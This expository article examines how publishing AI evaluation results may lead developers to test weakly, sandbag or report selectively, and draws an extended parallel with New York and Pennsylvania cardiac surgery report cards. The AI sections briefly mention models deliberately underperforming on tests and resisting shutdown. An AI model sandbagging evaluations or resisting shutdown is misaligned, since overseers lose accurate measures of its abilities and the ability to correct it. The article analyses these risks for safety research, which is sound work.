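# How publishing AI evaluation results might distort what developers test and report

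## What AI evaluations measure and how publishing them could change them

AI developers test their models before and after release, and many publish some of the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that governments set up after a 2023 summit, defines evaluations broadly as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential effects. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests when they decide whether and how to release a model. Some of the tests concern weapons, such as those that measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. A developer whose model scores low on such a test can announce the result and expect good press. Because the same developer often runs the test and decides how much work to put into it, it may have little reason to try hard to raise the score.

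Publishing test results gives those being tested a reason to change what they test, how hard they test it and what they report. This concern predates AI. The best-documented case is the publication of heart surgeons' death rates in New York and Pennsylvania, where one influential but disputed study found that surgery shifted toward healthier patients.

The public learns about AI evaluation results mainly from model reports, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. These are often called "system cards" or "model cards". Outside groups also publish scorecards, which grade or rank several providers on a common scale. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the written safety policies of 12 companies, and scores for openness about test results ranged from 0% to 77%.

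### Ability and behaviour

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and most discussion of these tests follows that distinction. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or give workable instructions for a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully, for example by resisting an attempt to shut it down. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Under that rule, the capability evaluation is used to establish the worst case, and good behaviour has to be shown separately.

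The two measurements can diverge considerably. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation for studying the criminal potential of language models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed steps without failure at almost the same rate, 85.2% and 84.2%. Their rates of what the paper calls "over-harm" were 18.3% and 5.0%, a difference that a reader who saw only the execution rates would miss.

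Mistakes in the two kinds of test also have different consequences. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a developer that underestimates a model's abilities may release it with too few safeguards and too little monitoring, while a developer that misjudges a model's behaviour may let it act on its own where it should not.

### How effort and conditions shape a score

A score on a capability test depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques. Testers can give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, have several copies of the model criticise one another, or prompt it to break a task into parts. The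 institute says these methods can improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute.

Testers can also miss an ability for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance. *The Elicitation Game* describes many such cases, some of them long after a model's release.

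Weak elicitation means testing with too little of this effort, on purpose or not, so that the score understates what the model can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that outside tests sometimes suggest stronger abilities than the companies' own tests do. Sandbagging is narrower because it is deliberate. A developer can arrange it, for example by training a model to fail certain questions, or the model can deliberately underperform on its own. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues covers only underperformance by the model or system, but a reader of a published score has reason to care about both kinds.

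Test conditions are the settings under which a tester obtains a score: the model version, the tools, the time, the number of attempts, the choice of tasks, and whether safeguards are on or off. Each can change the score. A model with internet access can do more, including more harm, than the same model without it, so *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) predicts that it will need different and probably stricter tests. A model that refuses to answer because of its safeguards will get a low score that reveals little about what it could do if someone got around them. This is one reason *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting results both with and without safeguards.

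The number of attempts is the easiest condition to quantify. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on one try in ten, and its tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.9^k, or 10% for one try, 72% for twelve and over 99% for fifty. These numbers of tries are realistic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what eight developers reported about their tests, records twelve tries for OpenAI's GPT-5 on hacking challenges and between ten and fifty for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in cybersecurity tests. Whether fifty is the fair number depends on the threat. An attacker who breaks into a server knows at once which try worked, whereas a failed attempt at growing a virus may take months.

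A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the tester did not find. A developer that wants to justify a release needs an upper bound on the risk, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how badly things could go in a particular setting. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* advises treating the results as lower bounds. Both are reasonable, and better elicitation brings the two bounds closer together. For misuse by people, Redwood Research's criterion is that the testers must be more capable than the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors might plausibly meet that criterion for lone terrorists, but they are expensive.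 A quick test by two people may produce a lower score that looks much the same in a headline.

### Which result is good news

Whether developers are tempted to overstate or understate a result depends on the test. A high score on a coding or mathematics leaderboard attracts customers and investors, so developers are tempted to overstate it. A developer will give the model every tool and many attempts, and may let test questions slip into the training data, which inflates the score. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a low score is reassuring, so developers are tempted to understate what the model can do. A company could therefore have commercial reasons to test a model exhaustively on coding and only lightly on dangerous capabilities for the same model report. Developers also hope to find little in behaviour tests. Finding bad conduct takes a search across many different situations, so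 a developer that tries only a few will probably have none to report.

Shevlane and colleagues observe that dangerous abilities often go along with general ability, so an alarming score can also advertise a model's general ability. This seems especially likely in cybersecurity, where attackers and paying defenders use the same skill to find flaws. The incentive to understate results should be stronger for biological weapons, because hardly anyone wants to buy that ability. Even there, developers do not always act as a simple account of incentives would predict. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

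### Four responses to publication

A developer that expects its results to become public can improve the model, choose easier test cases, put less effort into testing, or report less. Publication is meant to encourage the first response. The other three make the published record look better without changing the model.

A better evaluation score can reflect a safer model. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and a low score on a test of that knowledge would then reflect a real improvement. But a developer can also improve the score without making the model safer, by training it on the test itself. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in tests but not on the road.

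On some published metrics, a program can outscore real models without reading its input. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark on which models label records as safe or unsafe, and found that 52.7% of its 571 records are labeled "unsafe". The headline metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches them all and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. That beat five of the 21 real models in the comparison, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

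A surgeon who wants better results can choose healthy patients. A developer that wants a low score on a weapons test can choose tasks the model will fail, either because they are unrealistically hard or because they require a tool the model lacks. Testing an early, weaker version of the model also lowers the score.

Weak elicitation means trying less hard to draw out what a model can do, and in dangerous-capability testing it makes the model look safer. Surgery has no real counterpart, since a surgeon who makes less effort loses more patients and gets worse results. Weak elicitation also saves money and time, so it does not require bad faith. A team with a release date may stop testing once the result looks acceptable.

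Reporting less ranges from vague wording to selective reporting, in which a developer runs several tests or versions and publishes only the favourable ones. The Future of Life Institute's table has "Not Mentioned" beside five of its eight developers: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. This omission is hard to interpret, because they may have done little elicitation or done a lot without reporting it.

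The same difficulty applies to changes in scores over time. Any of the four responses could lower published dangerous-capability scores, and an outsider would need information about the tests, beyond the scores, to distinguish between the responses.

### Publication and penalty

Publishing a result is separate from the penalties that may follow it, such as a pause in training, a fine or lost sales. Shevlane and colleagues recommended both that developers consider reporting results to outsiders and that sufficiently worrying results delay a planned training run or pause one under way.

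Either can exist without the other, however. Some companies have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Such a company has a reason to test weakly even if nobody outside it sees the score. If no rule applies to a published result, it may do some harm to the developer's reputation or have no effect. Lost sales belong partly to both, since customers can react only to results they have heard about.

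Penalties for failing tests can distort results even when no one is dishonest. Shevlane and colleagues warn that if developers drop every training method whose models fail the safety tests, the field may, over the long run, select for methods that produce models that only appear safe. This could happen even if no scores were published.

The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. If publicity distorts the tests, developers should test more honestly when they can give their results to a regulator in confidence. Confidentiality will not help much if the distortion comes from fear of a pause or a fine, particularly when the regulator who receives the results can also order the pause.

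### The case for publishing

The argument for publishing evaluation results starts with developers knowing more about their models than outsiders do. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. Market pressure does not correct this, because many of the possible harms would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose ground to a less careful rival. Publication gives outsiders results they can check and puts the developer's reputation at stake.

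Shevlane and colleagues also had practical uses in mind. A developer that reports an alarming result can warn others against using the training method that produced it. One that shares its risk assessment before release gives critics a chance to find flaws in its reasoning while they can still be fixed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers that describe how they use and restrict their models internally can earn more trust than those that say nothing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want independent evaluators working inside the companies to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so a company could remove sensitive information but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

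The possibility of distortion is a weaker objection to publishing evaluation results than it may seem, because a developer that publishes nothing can also test badly, and outsiders can't notice. The Future of Life Institute could count the missing accounts of elicitation only because developers publish model reports and readers know what a good one contains.

Publishing some evaluation results can cause harm. Evidence that a model can do something new and destructive may encourage others to pursue the same ability. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the atomic bomb; it has been said that the most valuable secret of the 1940s was that one could be built. Competitors who learn from a published score that they are behind may also cut their own safety work to catch up. As a compromise for reports between developers, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose that a model has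 passed some high threshold of dangerous ability but withhold the details until release.

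## Cardiac surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

In coronary artery bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. In 1988, New York's health commissioner received figures showing that the state's hospitals had differed widely for several years in how many patients died soon after heart surgery. Officials could not tell how much of the difference came from the care and how much from how sick the patients were, according to a history of the state's heart registries by Hannan and colleagues (2012). The state began a registry of heart operations in 1989 to find out.

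New York published its first cardiac surgery results, known as report cards, in 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Is More Information Better?* that the report cards left patients worse off on balance, at least in the first few years. Other researchers credit the report cards with part of a steep fall in deaths.

### What the two states published

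New York's hospitals report to the registry whether each bypass patient died in hospital and which of roughly 40 conditions the patient had beforehand, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. The state uses these records for risk adjustment, which corrects a published result for how hard the cases were. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) describes the steps. A statistical model uses the recorded conditions to estimate each patient's chance of dying, and the average of these estimates across a hospital's patients is its expected death rate. The state divides the hospital's actual rate by its expected rate and multiplies the result by the statewide rate. If the model predicts four deaths, six occur and the statewide rate is 3%, the hospital's risk-adjusted rate is 4.5%.

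The Department of Health released the first hospital figures, both raw and risk-adjusted, in December 1990, but withheld the surgeons' names. While the names were still withheld, the Los Angeles Times article *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor's Record of Competence?* described a "Dr. X" in New York, whom patients had no way to identify. Dr. X had lost 17 of every 100 bypass patients in a year, while some colleagues lost fewer than five.

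The newspaper Newsday sued the state health department for the surgeons' figures under the state's freedom of information law. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, explain on the department's behalf that it resisted because most surgeons did too few operations in a year to have a stable death rate, and readers could easily misinterpret the numbers. The department lost, and Newsday published the figures in December 1991. Doctors were furious, and the committee of physicians that advised the state voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals hide each surgeon's identity in the data they sent. Under a compromise in 1992, the state pooled three years of results and named only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time.

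Even over 200 operations, chance can affect a surgeon's recorded death rate a lot. A surgeon whose true death rate is 2.8% will lose 5.6 patients out of 200 on average, but nearly two in five such surgeons would have a recorded rate of 1.5% or less, or of 4% or more, by chance alone.

Pennsylvania named both hospitals and surgeons from its first report card, in November 1992. According to *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2010), the state agency calculates the range of death rates to expect given a surgeon's patients, then rates the surgeon's actual death rate as lower than expected, as expected or higher than expected. The agency sent the early editions to hospitals, surgeons, public libraries, business groups, legislators, the press and anyone who asked. It did not put them on its website until 1998.

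### How refusing patients changes a death rate

Suppose 100 patients need bypass surgery. Eighty have a 1% risk of dying in surgery, and the other twenty, who are sicker, have a 10% risk. If a surgeon operates on all of them, an average of 2.8 will die, 0.8 from the healthier group and 2.0 from the sicker one, for a published death rate of 2.8%. If the surgeon refuses ten of the sicker patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 will die, and the rate falls to 2.0%.

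The ten refused patients still have heart disease. If 20% of them die without surgery, that is two deaths, and total deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8, an increase of more than a third. The published rate nevertheless falls by more than a quarter, because the refused patients are no longer in the denominator, the full set of cases over which a rate is calculated.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that 20% of refused patients would die without surgery. If 10% died, the total would stay at 2.8, and at any lower rate refusing them would save lives. Dranove and colleagues accept that a shift toward healthier patients could be an improvement if surgeons had been operating on too many very sick people.

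Perfect risk adjustment would remove the reward for refusing sick patients, because the expected number of deaths would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 along with the actual number, and the surgeon's adjusted rate would not change. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why surgeons and hospitals might avoid them anyway.

Doctors know things about a patient that statisticians do not. The registry may correctly record that a patient has diabetes without showing how severe it is. Suppose the model therefore puts the risk of the sicker patients in the example at 5%. With all 100 patients, the surgeon has 2.8 deaths against 1.8 expected, a ratio of 1.56. After refusing ten of the sicker patients, the surgeon has 1.8 deaths against 1.3 expected, and the ratio improves to 1.38.

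Weak surgeons and hospitals have an additional reason to prefer healthy patients. If skill matters most in difficult cases, a mediocre surgeon who operates mainly on healthy people will get nearly the same results as an excellent one, and readers of the report card will struggle to tell them apart. Dranove and colleagues have only circumstantial evidence that skill matters more for the sick, chiefly that sick patients will travel further and pay more to reach a good hospital.

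The last reason is fear of bad luck, which would apply even if the adjustment were right on average. A few unexpected deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of the rankings and ruin their reputation, but a few unexpected survivals don't help as much. Sicker patients add more of this risk. In the example, a patient with a 10% risk of death adds about nine times as much variance to the surgeon's death count as a patient with a 1% risk (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.01 × 0.99). A cautious surgeon might therefore refuse the sicker patient even without expecting that patient to worsen their results on average.

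### Comparing heart attack patients across states

To find out whether any of this happened, Dranove and colleagues needed a group of patients that surgeons could not choose, so they studied people who had had heart attacks. Anyone who survives the first moments of a heart attack is generally taken to hospital, however risky local surgeons consider the case. Bypass surgery is usually elective, so a surgeon can decline to do it. About 16% of elderly heart attack patients had the operation in 1994. By following all the heart attack patients, the researchers included those whom surgeons had refused.

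Their data came from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and covered about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured how sick a patient was mainly by hospital spending on that patient in the year before. This measure is coarse because about seven in ten heart attack patients had no such spending, so someone with a badly diseased heart who had stayed out of hospital counted as healthy.

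The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the states with report cards to the change elsewhere over the same years, so that nationwide trends cancel out. Between 1990 and 1994, average prior-year spending on bypass patients fell by 7.0% in New York and Pennsylvania and rose by 0.1% in all other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states, 8.5% and 9.4%. The people having surgery had therefore become healthier even though the people at risk had not. After adjusting for the type of hospital and other factors, Dranove and colleagues estimated that bypass patients' severity fell by between 3.7% and 5.3% relative to other states.

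This comparison assumes that nothing else changed in the two states at the same time. Dranove and colleagues tested the assumption by using only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey as the comparison, and separately by allowing New York and Pennsylvania to have a trend of their own. They also ran the main analysis with two starting dates for New York, 1991 and 1993, because the state did not officially name surgeons until 1992. The figures below are given in pairs, one for each date.

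### What happened to heart attack patients

The report cards raised the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year by 0.60 or 0.91 percentage points, on a base of 13.1%. All of the increase was among healthier patients, meaning those who had not been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, and the rate for sicker patients hardly changed.

On this comparison, the average bypass patient became healthier mainly because surgeons operated on a larger number of healthy people, which also lowers a published death rate. If the surgeon in the example refused nobody but operated on twenty more patients with a 1% risk, the rate would fall from 2.8% to 2.5%. The comparison with the three neighbouring states gives stronger evidence that surgeons turned sick people away. In that comparison, bypass surgery among sicker patients fell by 0.96 percentage points.

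Sicker patients also had less angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon instead of operating. Against a base of 8.76%, the share who had it dropped by 1.50 points with one starting date and by 1.72 with the other. This is odd if surgeons were only protecting their bypass results, because angioplasty is the obvious alternative for patients they refuse. Dranove and colleagues suggest that the report cards made hospitals more cautious about every invasive treatment for sick patients. They could not observe those decisions, so this is a conjecture.

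The rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more among sicker patients than among healthier ones, against a base of 9.4% for all heart attack patients. The healthier patients' rate fell slightly, so the sicker patients' rate rose by about 2.1 points. The rate of repeat heart attacks also rose by about 0.5 points more among sicker patients, against a base of 5.5%. Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.82 points with the later starting date and did not change significantly with the earlier one.

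The drop in procedures cannot explain all of the extra heart failure, even if every missing procedure would have prevented a readmission. For every 100 sicker patients, hospitals did between one and two fewer bypass operations and angioplasties combined, yet about two more patients were readmitted with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues point to delays in treatment, which they found, and to other changes in care that they could not observe in their data.

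The report cards may have helped some sick patients. After they appeared, heart attack patients at teaching hospitals in the two states were sicker on average, and individual hospitals had a less varied mix of patients. Dranove and colleagues interpret this as better matching, with the most difficult cases going to the hospitals best equipped for them. Wang and colleagues object that this was inferred without using the report cards' ratings of particular hospitals and surgeons. In their own study of Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005, healthier and sicker patients avoided low-rated surgeons to a similar degree, which does not fit the matching explanation.

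Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4%, although the increase was smaller and not statistically significant in the comparison with neighbouring states. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done net harm, because costs rose, sicker patients had worse outcomes, and healthier patients gained little medical benefit.

Earlier researchers had looked only at people who had surgery. When Dranove and colleagues did the same with their own Medicare data, the report cards appeared to save lives:

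| Estimated effect of report cards, within a year | All heart attack patients | Patients who had bypass surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | up 0.45 points (weak evidence) | down 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Readmission for a heart attack | no significant change | down 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Readmission for heart failure | up 0.5 points | up 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| Hospital spending | up about 4% | up 6% to 9% |

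They attribute the fall in deaths after surgery to surgeons choosing healthier patients. That may be right, but the two columns describe different populations. Only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had just had a heart attack, and better surgery could have helped the others without changing the first column.

### The fall in deaths after surgery

In *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) studied all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery without other heart surgery in New York from 1989 to 1992, at the 30 hospitals that offered it. Risk-adjusted mortality fell 41% over that period, from 4.17% to 2.45%, and they believe the reporting programme played a significant part.

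The raw death rate fell by less, from 3.52% to 2.78%, or 21%. The rest of the 41% comes from the adjustment, because hospitals reported sicker patients each year. If the patients really were sicker, New York's surgeons as a whole were not retreating from difficult cases. But a hospital can also improve its adjusted rate by recording more conditions for the same patients. The state checked for this by comparing samples of the data with patients' medical records. Chassin and colleagues report that these audits found no significant difference in expected mortality.

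This seems to conflict with the finding that bypass patients became healthier, but the two groups of researchers measured different things. Hannan and colleagues counted medical conditions and compared New York with its own past, while Dranove and colleagues used earlier hospital spending and compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country. New York's patients could have had more recorded conditions every year and still become healthier relative to patients elsewhere.

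*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) compared New York with the rest of the country. If surgeons in the state were refusing patients, more New Yorkers should have gone elsewhere for surgery. Instead, the share of elderly New Yorkers who had bypass surgery out of state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, against 19% nationally. These death rates are not adjusted for risk, so changes in how hospitals recorded risk cannot explain the decline. A shift toward healthier patients could have, but Peterson and colleagues found that patients' risk was increasing.

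They also found that elderly heart attack patients in New York had become more likely to have bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues found the same, but the average is not reassuring by itself, because their breakdown shows that surgery can become more common overall without becoming more common for sicker patients. The figures on travel are also disputed. Cutler and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Omoigui and others in which a larger share of high-risk patients left New York for surgery after the report cards began. Peterson and colleagues' data covered only people aged 65 or over and stopped at the end of 1992, as California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* noted when the study appeared. The data therefore ended about a year after Newsday first printed surgeons' names.

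Even if the improvement was real, the report cards may not have caused it. Deaths after bypass surgery were falling across the country, and from 1990 to 1992 they fell about as fast in Massachusetts, which had no report card, as in New York. *Cardiac surgery report cards* (2001), a statistical review, adds that publication may have mattered less than hospitals' internal quality programmes.

Cutler and colleagues avoided comparing states by comparing New York hospitals with one another from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having unusually high mortality, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of the average hospital's volume. All of the loss was among patients with below-average risk. The number of high-risk patients did not change, although it would be expected to fall if these hospitals were turning away sicker patients to improve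 their figures. The hospitals' risk-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.82% before they were identified. Some of that fall was probably chance, since a hospital tends to do better after an unusually bad period. But the fall lasted for three years, and hospitals with unusually low mortality did not show a comparable rise.

### Surgeons who stopped operating

A state's death rate can also fall because its worst surgeons leave. Hannan, Kumar and colleagues (1995), in *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality*, found that risk-adjusted mortality between 1989 and 1992 fell by 60% among surgeons who did 50 or fewer bypass operations a year, compared with 34% among those who did more than 150. The drop was larger in the low-volume group partly because surgeons with high death rates left and partly because new surgeons did markedly better. But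 low-volume surgeons treated less than 8% of patients, and mortality also fell among busier surgeons, so departures cannot explain most of the statewide decline.

Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, found that surgeons with the highest patient mortality were still much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card. According to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*, 20% of the worst-performing quarter of surgeons stopped doing bypass surgery in New York, compared with 5% of the rest. Jha and Epstein traced 25 of those who had left. Nine had retired, seven had taken jobs that did not involve treating patients, and nine were still doing bypass surgery in other states. Of the 18 who answered questions about their decision, ten said the report card had not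 influenced it.

If the departing surgeons were bad at the operation, New York's patients benefited when they left, and studies that cover only the first few years would miss much of that benefit. Some of the benefit came from shifting the risk to patients in other states. Some of the surgeons may have been competent but unlucky, because a mortality rate based on a few hundred operations can vary a lot by chance.

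The report cards seem to have had little effect on where patients went for surgery, though the evidence is mixed. Jha and Epstein found that hospitals and surgeons with good results did not gain market share, even though patients who chose a top performer from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose from the bottom quarter. Chassin and colleagues likewise found that the hospitals with significantly high mortality in 1989 treated 8.7% of bypass patients that year and 9.5% in 1993. However, Cutler and colleagues found that hospitals with bad ratings lost patients, and Wang and colleagues found the same for low-rated surgeons in Pennsylvania. A bad result could still end a surgeon's career without many patients leaving first.

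### Evidence that surgeons refused patients

None of the studies of death rates could observe surgeons turning patients away. For *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons and cardiologists (the heart specialists who refer patients for surgery) in 1995. Among the surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

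Dranove and colleagues overstate the result when they write that 63% of surgeons accepted only healthier candidates, because the surgeons said they were less willing to operate, not that they refused. The doctors also disliked the report cards, which gave them a motive to describe the cards as harmful. Among them, 79% complained of inadequate risk adjustment, and only 10% considered the published death rates very important in judging a surgeon. The cardiologists' answers provide some support, since their own results were not on the report card. But they might have blamed publication for refusals that would have happened anyway, and the survey had no comparison group in a state without report cards.

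*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of New York surgeons that came closer to isolating the effect of publication. The surgeons considered two hypothetical patients with the same risk of dying. One needed a bypass, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, an operation whose results the state did not publish. 66% of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. This rules out a general reluctance to take risks as the explanation, though the survey recorded what surgeons said they would do, not what they did.

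Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do healthcare report cards cause providers to select patients*, found no sign of selection in Pennsylvania. They studied the first three years of the 1990s, when hospitals and surgeons already had a reason to improve their future ratings but patients could not yet see any, so patients choosing better surgeons could not explain any changes. The report cards lowered mortality among bypass patients by 0.05 percentage points. Better surgery and healthier patients would both have lowered mortality, so Chen and Meinecke concluded that neither had occurred. Surgeons may not have worried about the ratings until the public could read them, in which case the result is weak evidence about what they did afterwards.

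Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that Chen and Meinecke also criticise the 2003 study for not separating surgeons' choice of patients from patients' choice of surgeons. This criticism is fair for the results for individual hospitals but has less force against the statewide result, because a patient who moves between New York hospitals does not change the state's average.

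Healthcare Economist's *Are high-quality cardiac surgeons less likely to operate on high-risk patients* (2007) summarises a study by Glance and others in which New York's better surgeons did treat high-risk patients. This fits the argument that weak surgeons have the most to gain from avoiding such patients. It could also mean that better-rated surgeons were more inclined to record their patients as high-risk, which would have improved their ratings.

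### The long run

The 2003 study covers four years after New York's first release and two after Pennsylvania's. Dranove and colleagues say this is too short to judge the policy as a whole, because most of the same surgeons were still operating, with much the same skills. Over a longer period, bad surgeons could leave and hospitals could invest in better care, and the benefits might outweigh the early harm. The departures from New York suggest that at least the first of these changes happened.

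Dranove and colleagues also warn against concluding that report cards are harmful in general. New York and Pennsylvania reported only on patients who had an operation, so a surgeon could keep a patient out of the results by declining to operate. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has a given illness instead, so that patients who are refused surgery are still counted.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. Leivaditis and colleagues call avoiding high-risk patients the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting in heart surgery, but they also find modest improvements in some outcomes. Their review is narrative and does not formally assess the quality of each study, so it cannot establish which effect is larger.

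Repeating the original comparison over a longer period would be difficult. California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Virginia have since introduced similar report cards, leaving fewer states to compare with. Angioplasty has also replaced bypass surgery for many patients. New York has never stopped publishing, and the New York State Department of Health's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* still releases results for hospitals and individual doctors every year.

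## Risk adjustment, excluded cases and confidential feedback in heart care

Even in New York, which has worked on its method since 1989, risk adjustment does not fully remove the incentive to refuse sick patients, so states and surgeons have tried other remedies. New York excluded some of the most dangerous cases from its published figures, other states counted everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had a procedure, and surgeons in northern New England compared their results among themselves.

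### How New York adjusts a death rate

A hospital's adjusted rate is its ratio of actual to expected deaths, multiplied by the statewide death rate. It estimates what the hospital's death rate would have been with a typical mix of the state's patients.

New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) lists 38 hospitals that did bypass surgery in 2015, when the statewide death rate was 1.56%. Four of them had these results:

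| Hospital | Patients | Deaths | Actual rate | Expected rate | Adjusted rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11% | 1.25% | 2.62% | 1.26% to 4.82% |
| Maimonides | 255 | 8 | 3.14% | 2.28% | 2.14% | 0.92% to 4.22% |
| Bassett | 74 | 2 | 2.70% | 1.02% | 4.13% | 0.46% to 14.91% |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67% | 2.06% | 12.60% | 4.60% to 27.43% |

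A larger share of patients died at Maimonides than at Buffalo General, but Maimonides's patients were much sicker. The model predicted about six deaths at each hospital. Eight patients died at Maimonides and ten at Buffalo General, so Maimonides had the lower risk-adjusted death rate.

The confidence interval is the range of rates compatible with a hospital's results after allowing for chance. Bassett's is very wide, and if one of the two patients who died there had survived, its adjusted rate would have been about 2.1% instead of 4.1%. University Hospital in Brooklyn was the only hospital whose whole interval lay above the state average, and no hospital's lay entirely below it. The report therefore gave patients good reason to avoid University Hospital but little statistical basis for choosing among the other 37.

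A hospital's risk-adjusted death rate depends on which deaths are counted as well as on how many are predicted. New York includes patients who die after leaving hospital but within 30 days of surgery. Counting only deaths in hospital would have missed about one death in five in 2015, giving a rate of 1.26%, and a hospital could have improved its figures by discharging patients earlier.

### Where the adjustment fails

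In the earlier example, the model underestimated the risk of the sick patients the surgeon refused. A surgeon can also gain by refusing patients when the model is right on average. Suppose again that 80 of 100 patients have a 1% risk of dying. The model gives the other 20 a 10% risk, but the surgeon can tell from examining them that 10 have a 5% risk and 10 have a 15% risk.

A surgeon who operates on all 100 patients will lose 2.8 on average, as the model predicts. If the surgeon still takes all the healthy patients but only the ten sicker ones with a 5% risk, the average falls to 1.3 deaths, 0.8 among the healthy and 0.5 among the sick. The model predicts 1.8 deaths because it still assigns each of those ten patients a 10% risk. The ratio of actual to expected deaths drops from 1 to 0.72, and with a statewide rate of 2.8%, the surgeon's adjusted rate drops to 2.0% even though the surgeon's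 skill has not changed.

This surgeon would gain nothing by refusing all twenty sicker patients, because the remaining patients would have 0.8 deaths against 0.8 expected. The surgeon would do best to look for patients who are healthier than their records show. This selection is hard to detect because the surgeon still treats patients whom the registry classes as high-risk.

A registry could close this gap by recording whatever distinguishes the two groups of ten. But each added condition gives hospitals another way to record patients as sicker than they are, which is known as upcoding. If the surgeon operates on all 100 patients but records ten of the healthy ones as belonging to the 10% group, expected deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.7 and the ratio falls to 0.76. *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions*, a commentary in an Australian medical journal, reports evidence of upcoding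 among angioplasty patients.

New York audits samples of patients' medical files, looks for unusual frequencies in the data, and compares the registry with other state records. It makes hospitals correct significant errors and then monitors those hospitals. These checks work best on clearly defined conditions, such as being on dialysis, and can do little about a surgeon's unrecorded impression that a patient is too frail for surgery.

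### Leaving out the most dangerous cases

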